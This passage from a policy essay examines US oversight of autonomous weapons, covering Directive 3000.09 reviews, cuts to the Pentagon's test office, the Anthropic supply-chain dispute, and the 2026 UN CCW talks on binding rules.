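As Lawfare points out, the directive determines which weapons need an extra review beyond the usual ones. It does not ban any type of weapon. It also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This does not require a person to approve every attack.

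A new weapon goes through these steps:

1. Program officials classify the weapon by who selects its targets.
2. They check whether it falls under an exemption.
3. If it does not, three senior officials must approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
4. Developers and testers check the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon has to finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it has to stop or ask the operator.
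5. Three officials must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the research chief.
6. Engineers retest the weapon after changes, to make sure that its safety features still work. A large enough change to its software, mission or targets can require a new senior review.

The deputy secretary can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need," according to Breaking Defense.

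Everything depends on the first step:

| Category | Who selects the target | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A person selects a target or a specific group of targets | A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Software selects while a person watches and can intervene | Phalanx in automatic mode | No for certain defensive uses; otherwise yes |
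| Other autonomous | Software selects without further input | A radar hunter like Israel's Harpy | Yes, if it uses lethal force |

The defensive exemption covers supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets. This is sensible for a gun that has five seconds to stop a missile. But because an aircraft counts as equipment even with a crew inside, the exemption would probably also cover the Patriot missile system, which killed three friendly airmen in 2003.

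The exemption matters more now that armies need automatic defenses against drones. Hegseth issued guidance in November 2026 to shorten the approval process for such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A gun that shoots at small drones around an airfield may face no senior review, even though friendly drones will often be flying nearby.

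The directive also sets no maximum error rate. Its 2012 text, as quoted by FAS, states the purpose as "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that lead to unintended attacks. Without such a limit, reviewers have no fixed basis for deciding how many trials are enough.

### Has anyone used the senior review?

Apparently no weapon went through the directive's senior review in its first decade. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. A Pentagon official confirmed in 2022 that no program had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

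The Pentagon has since said less about its review of autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had gone through the review or would do so.

Breaking Defense suggested that the record was empty because either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the department had granted waivers. Program managers may also have kept a person in the targeting process partly to avoid needing a review. That would count as a success for the directive, since it would have influenced designs even without a review. But outsiders cannot tell whether this happened or officials simply bypassed the review.

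The 2023 revision was supposed to make the process easier to use. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "meant to give a green light" to managers, because they would know which criteria they had to satisfy. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the added review requirements but criticized some of the new definitions.

### The 2026 rewrite and the dispute over definitions

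On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. The stated reason was to keep pace with AI. It is unclear from the public record whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest version available to examine.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed. In a letter to Hegseth, he asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). A yearly review is reasonable for technology that changes this fast, but ninety days is short for a policy whose main process may never have been used, because officials have little experience to learn from.

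The definitions are in dispute because much of target selection now happens in software that is not part of any weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software "kill chain," the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system itself. Suppose a program sorts through 1,000 vehicles in drone footage and recommends 20 for attack, and an officer approves each one in ten seconds. Under the current definition, a person has selected the targets, so the missile is semi-autonomous. But the officer may know little beyond what the program displayed, like the Patriot crews who trusted their screens.

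A broader definition would bring such programs under review. It might also cover mapping and intelligence software that has many other uses, which could give the senior reviewers more cases than they can examine properly.

*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors a more limited update. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS also saw no need for a broad rewrite. Its *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* criticized officials for having begun to use terms such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems" without defining them.

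Part of the difficulty is the phrase "specific target groups" in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator who selects three tanks at a crossroads has made most of the decision, but selecting "enemy armor in this valley" leaves much more of it to the software. CFR reads the definition of an autonomous weapon as excluding munitions that circle and wait before striking a target that a person chose in advance. That reading is clear when the target is a single vehicle, but much less so when it is all the enemy armor in a valley. Limits on the area, the duration and the number of possible targets would be easier to apply than another general definition.

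### The test office after the cuts

A senior official who signs off on a weapon needs evidence from someone who did not build it. The operational test office (DOT&E) oversees that evidence, and in May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30. It later recovered to 45. GAO lists the positions by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
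| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89, not 126, perhaps because it omits two directorates that the office closed, one of which handled emerging technologies. The land warfare staff, who would oversee a program like FCS today, lost the most positions of any listed area and regained only one.

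The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even so, the number of programs per civilian position rose from about two to almost four.

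Oversight is thinnest on the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast route. In February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand this work. Staff told GAO they worried the services could use the fast route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. They also reported a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, including jamming.

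Hegseth justified the cuts by saying an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that slowed weapons delivery, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. The memorandum projected savings of $300 million a year. That November, Hegseth gave a broader reason: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

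This argument has some merit because troops also face danger while they wait for a weapon. In December 2026, GAO put the average wait for a new system at 12 years. But cutting the testers does not fix the unrealistic plans that GAO blames for many delays.

The military services run most of the tests themselves, but the Pentagon's testing office helps make sure that their test plans are sound. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, described the office's job as keeping people honest.

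GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the smaller office missed. This is weak reassurance because the cuts were recent and, with fewer people looking, such a fault is less likely to be reported. GAO suggested that lawmakers consider whether to require the office to oversee programs on the fast route, which are outside its formal mandate.

### Responsible AI and requirements

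The department has a separate set of AI principles, which it calls Responsible AI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reports that officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department that February.

At that point the office had filled three of its ten Responsible AI positions. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

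Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) notes that officials told GAO the office was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a reorganization that moved it under the research and engineering chief. The office had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. Andrew Mapes, one of its senior officials, said the move let it work "much more quickly," according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The department accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and give the council a charter.

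The division mostly produces tools and advice, and it would not approve weapons even if all ten positions were filled. The staff shortage therefore hurts the units that want its help. While the council was not meeting, officials from four parts of the department ran into problems they thought it could have helped with.

GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI use each. Four said that none of their system's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten cases cannot represent all 378, but they show that some projects move ahead without answers to basic questions.

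Another check comes earlier, when the military decides what to buy. In January 2026 the Pentagon replaced its joint process for approving requirements and gave the services more authority (Bertuca, 2026, *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process*). GAO found in its December report that department-level officials were shifting their focus from overseeing individual systems to larger issues.

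This could prevent the kind of outside interference that turned the Navy's uncrewed strike aircraft into a patrol aircraft. It also means fewer people outside a service will ask whether a particular weapon makes sense. GAO found the services' own reforms incomplete. The services plan to consult more of the people affected, but they have not fully adopted step-by-step development or given managers of related programs enough power to trade one capability for another.

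### Limits set by suppliers

A software company can also restrict what the military does with its product. In early 2026 this led to a public dispute between the department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the department had called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, according to GAO.

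The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, Bot Mutiny reports. Companies normally request this after losing before a smaller panel of judges.

Trump's June memorandum increased the pressure on suppliers. According to Small Wars Journal, it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to its policy, and limits waivers to one year.

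The department has a good argument that officials who answer to voters should decide how to use lawful weapons. A commander also cannot plan an operation around software that a company might withdraw. But a company has no general duty to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and it may know more than the buyer about how its model fails.

A supplier's limits are a weak check on weapons because they bind only that supplier's product, the company can drop them to win a contract, and the department can buy from a competitor. Still, when a supplier says its software is not reliable enough for a task, reviewers should ask for the test results behind that claim before they turn to another product.

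Contracts could do more good by giving the buyer access to evidence about a system than by prohibiting uses of it. One Air Force respondent to GAO's survey complained that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. Germany's trouble with Euro Hawk suggests that a buyer should demand this kind of documentation before signing.

### Do small programs escape notice?

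The size of FCS helped its critics, because a program expected to cost $159 billion drew yearly audits, hearings and its own section in the law. The first order in the Drone Dominance competition was for about 30,000 drones, which would cost roughly $150 million at $5,000 each, or about a thousandth of the FCS estimate. Drones bought in an order that small can go from a competition to the troops before an auditor has reason to look at them.

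Hegseth decided to treat drones under 55 pounds as consumables, like ammunition, and exempted them from the complex interoperability rules for larger equipment, according to SOFX's *Pentagon orders overhaul of US drone policy*. That exemption does not remove them from Directive 3000.09.

There are several reasons to doubt that a program's size is what matters. FCS was visible but still not easy to stop, and large programs attract contractors and legislators who defend them. Patriot was also large and well known, but nobody corrected its criteria for recognizing missiles before the Tornado shootdown. Cheap drones can become visible when the Pentagon requests enough of them at once, as Congress's reaction to the $54.6 billion request showed. The directive also applies to weapons because of what they do, regardless of cost.

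The argument is strongest for software updates. Suppose the military owns 60,000 drones that follow a target their pilots have marked. Ten engineers, each costing $300,000 a year, spend three months writing an update that lets a drone choose another vehicle if it loses the marked one. The work costs $750,000, or 0.25% of the $300 million the drones cost. No new weapon appears in the budget, but the drones have probably changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous. If they attack the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, using all 60,000 would result in about 60 wrong attacks.

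Under the directive, a change of that kind should lead to a new classification and a senior review. But someone has to notice the change and report it, and the person best placed to do so works for the program seeking the update. Congress also has less leverage because it has already paid for the drones.

The military can reverse a bad update in days if it keeps the old version and can still reach the drones, whereas the Army would have had to rebuild the FCS vehicles. Lighter review is therefore reasonable for changes to battery management or video quality. For changes to how a weapon selects targets, the trigger for review should be the new function and the number of weapons that will receive it, rather than the price.

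### What a reviewer could ask for

The checks below match the ways autonomy programs have failed. Most of the evidence is engineering data that a careful developer would want anyway. The delays are rough estimates, and several checks could run at the same time. For a sense of scale, user tests of FCS equipment in 2009 and 2010 took weeks to run, and fixing the faults they revealed took most of a year.

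| Failure | Evidence to demand | Who would judge it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature technology | Results from a prototype in realistic conditions, for each critical technology | A technical team independent of the program | Months if a prototype exists; years if it does not |
| Poor off-road driving | How often a person had to step in, on courses the developer had not seen | Army testers, using a plan approved by DOT&E | One to three months |
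| Parts that do not work together | A trial with a battalion's worth of radios and drones, under jamming | DOT&E | Six months to a year |
| Production money spent too early | A tested design and an independent cost estimate | The Pentagon's cost office, then Congress | About one budget year |
| Faults that appear only with users | Missions flown or driven by ordinary troops, with every failure recorded | DOT&E | Two to six months |
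| No committed user | Crews, training and upkeep in a service's yearly budget | The service's leaders and Congress | Little, if planning starts during development |
| Attacks on the wrong target | Error rates on secret scenes that include decoys, civilians and friendly forces | DOT&E, then the senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09 | Weeks with existing recordings; months to collect new ones |
| Crews who trust the machine too much | Exercises with false alarms and missing information | The service's test command | A few weeks per unit |
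| Updates that change the weapon | A list of changed functions and a repeat of the secret tests | A permanent test team; the senior reviewers if target selection changes | Days for a minor change; months for a new targeting function |

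## What the record implies for international rules

Directive 3000.09 binds only the American military, and a defense secretary can rewrite it. For more than ten years, states have discussed broader rules under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they gave their experts two more years to draft a text, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

### The 2026 decision

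The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has 128 member states. Members can add protocols, each covering one kind of weapon and binding only the states that join it. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people and is often cited as a ban that came before anyone had used the weapon. By May 2026, 111 states had joined that protocol. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol, and they have not added one since 2003.

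A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to write a list of elements for a possible agreement, and adopted the list by consensus on September 4, 2026. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the list covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator stepping in, but excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the moment.

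According to the list, states should keep such weapons under responsible human command and set suitable limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. Where feasible, someone should be able to switch the weapon off. States should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much.

Several governments thought too much had been cut from the list. At a meeting a few days later, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil complained that the final draft left out reliability, predictability and traceability, which all the earlier drafts had mentioned. Austria blamed a few delegations that had demanded large changes at the last minute.

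The review conference itself began badly. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), and the delegates never adopted one. They still had to choose between several plans for the experts' next task:

| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
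|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states seeking a treaty | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| The conference's decision | A text whose legal status is still open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The final document requires the experts to write the text by consensus and to recommend whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. Previously, their task was only to list elements. But the decision does not use the word "negotiate", and any one state can still block the recommendation in 2028. The conference put the cost of ten days of meetings at $348,700.

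### What governments and campaigners want

In September, the United States proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons. In a November working paper, it argued that a non-binding text would be best, because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians.

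Russia told the September meeting that existing law covers weapons with AI and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or bans. It agreed that people must control the weapons, but said the form of that control "should be left up to states to decide." In an earlier statement, Russia said that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama want a binding protocol and have argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating it. Other governments took positions in between. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, and India warned against stigmatizing new technology. Singapore also hoped for binding rules but said a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have the most advanced weapons.

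The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose behavior users cannot predict, and restricts the rest. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate." The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on weapons that target people, and its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) called for a one-year limit on negotiations.

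Counts of supporting states differ because they define support differently. During the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. Its monitoring team, Automated Decision Research, had earlier counted 130 states that had at some point expressed general support, and 76 that were willing to negotiate from the experts' text (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

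A UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, in October for the CCW to move to negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. But the resolution called only for "an instrument", so a state could vote for it without wanting a treaty.

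Supporters may have a way around the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots points out that under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of members (currently 65 states) can require the UN to convene a conference to negotiate a protocol. Of the 76 states willing to negotiate from the text, 70 are members, which looks like enough, but some may still decline to start negotiations despite American and Russian objections. The conference also could not make either country join the protocol.

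### Failure as a reason to wait

The history of autonomy programs partly supports governments that see no hurry to agree on rules. In the 1980s, DARPA expected a robot to drive at 80 km/h on roads by 1990, but in 2024 the Army's convoy trucks were still stopping for speed bumps. Rules written too early can also cover the wrong machines. A treaty drafted in 2003 might have covered the armed ground robots of Future Combat Systems (FCS), which never reached the field, but not the $300 guidance modules now sold for small drones in Ukraine.

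Weapons with narrower jobs, such as Phalanx and Harpy, were already choosing their own targets before the US Army's Future Combat Systems (FCS) program began. The weight, radio and cost problems that hurt FCS would not prevent a small drone from selecting a vehicle to attack.

Waiting is also risky because treaties take a long time. The experts needed three years to agree on a list of elements and have two more to turn it into a text, and states would then have to ratify any protocol. By contrast, American forces were using the LUCAS attack drone in combat less than a year after its maker won the contract. The Pentagon runs a drone competition about every six months, so it could hold roughly four before the experts finish.

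The record therefore supports delaying rules only for machines that nobody can yet build, such as a robot that could clear a building of enemy soldiers on its own. States are less likely to cover the wrong machine if they write rules about what a weapon does, as the experts did in September, instead of about a type of vehicle or drone.

### How much time is left

Others draw the opposite lesson, that the failures gave states time to make rules and that this time is running out. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports on an August appeal, which included the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line." Stop Killer Robots says armies are already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argued before the conference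 that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

The American record gives good reason to act quickly, because a weapon is easier to give up before anyone in the military has taken ownership of it. The Navy could drop the X-47B partly because no one in the service had done so, but the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command would give such machines a permanent owner. If the Pentagon keeps to its timetable, the command will begin operating in October 2027, about a year before the CCW experts have to report.

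The ban on blinding lasers also partly supports this argument. Armies have many other ways to stop enemy soldiers, so they lost little by giving up the laser. Autonomous targeting is harder to give up because it lets a weapon finish an attack after jamming has cut the link to its operator, and few alternatives work as well.

The time left to set restrictions also depends on the weapon. It has been too late for decades to restrict automatic defenses against missiles, and it is probably too late for drones that finish an attack on a target their pilot has marked. States may still have time to restrict weapons that search for people, or large numbers of drones that choose which vehicles to attack, because drones in Ukraine still depend heavily on their pilots.

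Governments had more than ten years for the talks and still disagree about whether new law is necessary, so lack of time doesn't explain why the talks produced so little. States can also sometimes agree on a ban after missing a deadline. Many agreed to ban antipersonnel mines in 1997, after armies had used them for decades. A deadline is most useful for a narrow rule that many states already support, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because armies would have less to give up now than in five years.

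### Making reliability the rule

Much of the program record suggests that the danger lies in weapons that work badly. One missile the Army tested in 2010 came down 25 kilometers from its target. Patriot's software misclassified a descending Tornado jet as a missile. Even a conscientious buyer may have too few trials to establish that a weapon rarely attacks the wrong target. This reasoning favors rules that require testing, predictable behavior and human control.

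Reliability and predictability are different, and a rule has to specify which it requires. A weapon is reliable if it usually does its job, and predictable if it does what its users expect, including when it fails. A missile that falls into an empty field whenever its seeker breaks down is unreliable but fairly predictable. One that hits its target 99 times in 100 and attacks a random vehicle the other time is much more reliable, but it may be more dangerous to civilians.

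Greater reliability can also increase the total harm, because armies use reliable weapons more. If a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 50 engagements and an army uses it 100 times, it will make about two wrong attacks. If a second weapon does so once in 1,000 engagements but the army uses it 60,000 times, it will make about 60. The army would be right to prefer the second weapon for any given attack, because each use is 20 times safer, but civilians would suffer 30 times as many mistakes.

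Campaigners also want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, even accurate ones, because they consider it wrong to let a machine decide whom to target. The program record can't settle this question because it contains a lot of evidence about errors but almost none about weapons designed to target people without human approval.

A rule on human control would have to require more than a person pressing a button, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did decide to fire.

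The record supports a rule on predictability better than most other proposals, because the evidence comes from weapons that armies built and tested. Combining this rule with limits on targets and area would be sensible, so that a mistake affects fewer people. The experts agreed on the limits but dropped the predictability rule. According to 日本時事新聞, the Red Cross noted that a ban on unpredictable weapons was left out of the final text despite broad support.

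### Restraint without a treaty

Some cancellations suggest that armies will reject bad autonomous weapons without outside rules. The Army recommended cancelling its boxed missile about three months after four of six missed their targets. It also cancelled SADARM and BAT, two munitions meant to find armored vehicles on their own. Commanders have reason to avoid a weapon that might attack their own troops, and that incentive is stronger than most treaty obligations because it applies even when nobody is checking compliance.

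But the official reasons for these decisions were mostly cost and military value. Armies also keep dangerous weapons they need. Patriot stayed in service after killing American and British airmen. The Army restricted when the system could fire because the victims were from friendly forces and their governments investigated. Civilians across a front line have much less influence over what an army buys.

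Cancellation is often temporary. Within months of cancelling the Robotic Combat Vehicle, the Army was asking companies for a cheaper replacement. The military lost interest in particular machines but never decided to do without such robots. An army that rejects a targeting system because its software is poor will want it again when the software improves.

Self-interest mainly stops armies from buying weapons that do not work, and these least need a treaty. The difficult cases are weapons that work well for their owner but endanger other people. Without a rule, an army that forgoes such a weapon has to worry that its rivals will buy it.

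### What outsiders could check

Other countries can detect a large vehicle program before the vehicles are fielded. FCS had its own budget lines and yearly audits. Even a secretive government has to test a robot weighing several tons outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

Software changes leave far fewer signs. An update that lets a drone choose another vehicle when it loses the one a person marked removes a human decision, but the drone keeps the same camera, computer and warhead, so it looks the same.

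Inspectors could ask to examine the software, but a government would have good reason to refuse, because an enemy who understands a target recognizer can learn to fool it. A digital fingerprint would reveal less. It is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. Inspectors could record the fingerprint of a drone's software and check months later that it still matched, without reading the software. They still would not know what the software does, and an army could install another version after they left.

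Limits set by hardware are easier to confirm than limits set by software. A drone that flies at 25 meters per second on a 20-minute battery can travel at most 30 kilometers, and anyone who captures one can measure the battery. But a circle with that radius covers about 2,800 square kilometers. If the operator sets a software limit of 2 kilometers around a chosen point, the area shrinks to about 13 square kilometers. That protects civilians far better, but outsiders would need the drone's records to confirm the limit.

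Such records could show the instructions an operator gave, the target the software chose and the time of any approval. They could reveal careless supervision, for example if an officer approved 20 targets in 200 seconds. Each entry could include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that later deletions would be easy to detect. But an attack drone destroys its own memory when it explodes, so it has to transmit the record first. Jamming can block that transmission, and the software is most likely to be acting alone when the drone is jammed.

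| Rule | What outsiders could check | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only certain kinds of target | Wreckage and damage at the site | Whether a person or software chose the target |
| Stay within a set area | The distance from launch to impact | The limit the operator set, unless the army shares its records |
| Stop after a set time | The longest flight the battery or fuel allows | A shorter limit set in software |
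| Keep records of each use | Whether records exist and have gaps | Whether the first entries were true |
| Keep a person in the decision | Approval times, if the army shares them | Whether the person understood what they approved |
| Meet a standard of reliability | Any test results the army publishes | Secret tests, and changes made since |

The first four rules can be at least partly checked, usually after an attack, but the last two mostly depend on trust. The experts' text includes limits on targets, area and duration, but no figures. The experts also dropped traceability, the measure that would have done most to make those limits checkable.

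A rule that outsiders cannot fully check may still be worth having. Much of the law of war works without inspectors. Officers can cite it to refuse an order, engineers can design weapons to comply with it, and investigators can use it to judge an attack afterward. But a government is less likely to accept a rule if cheating would give its enemy a large advantage. Requiring human approval for every attack has this problem, because an army that obeyed the rule would have to abort attacks whenever the enemy jammed its links. Area limits and record-keeping would probably put a compliant army at less of a disadvantage.

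The United States proposed voluntary exchanges, and India asked for something similar. Such exchanges would be easier to start than inspections and could help states that want to write better procedures. But each government would choose what to reveal, so the exchanges would be poor evidence that a rival was keeping its word.

### Evidence from other countries

Most of this record comes from the United States, and the evidence about other countries is much thinner:

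- **Russia:** The best-documented failure is the Uran-9 robot's trouble in Syria, which rests on press accounts of one researcher's talk.
- **Israel:** Harpy shows that an autonomous weapon could reach the field early, but there is little public evidence of how accurately it has performed in combat.
- **Turkey:** A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which it described as lethal autonomous weapons. It did not establish whether any of them had chosen a target without a person.
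- **China:** There is no public counterpart to GAO's audits, so outsiders cannot compare the failure rates of Chinese and American programs.

Other countries may cancel as many autonomy programs as the United States without disclosing it, in which case the American record only looks unusually bad. Or they may fail less often because they choose simpler machines. The United States, with no enemy on its border, could also abandon weapons that a country facing one might have kept.

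The bias matters most for the claims that rules can wait and that armies will restrain themselves, because both assume that other governments behave like the American one. The case for testing and predictability depends less on how a particular government behaves. A Chinese or Turkish developer needs as many independent trials as an American one to show that a weapon rarely attacks the wrong target, and an enemy can try to deceive any country's weapon.

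Public evidence about how autonomous weapons perform is scarcest for some of the countries whose agreement matters most. Russia and Israel voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. These countries have less reason to accept limits if their weapons perform better than the American record suggests. If the weapons perform worse, outsiders may not find out until soldiers have used them.
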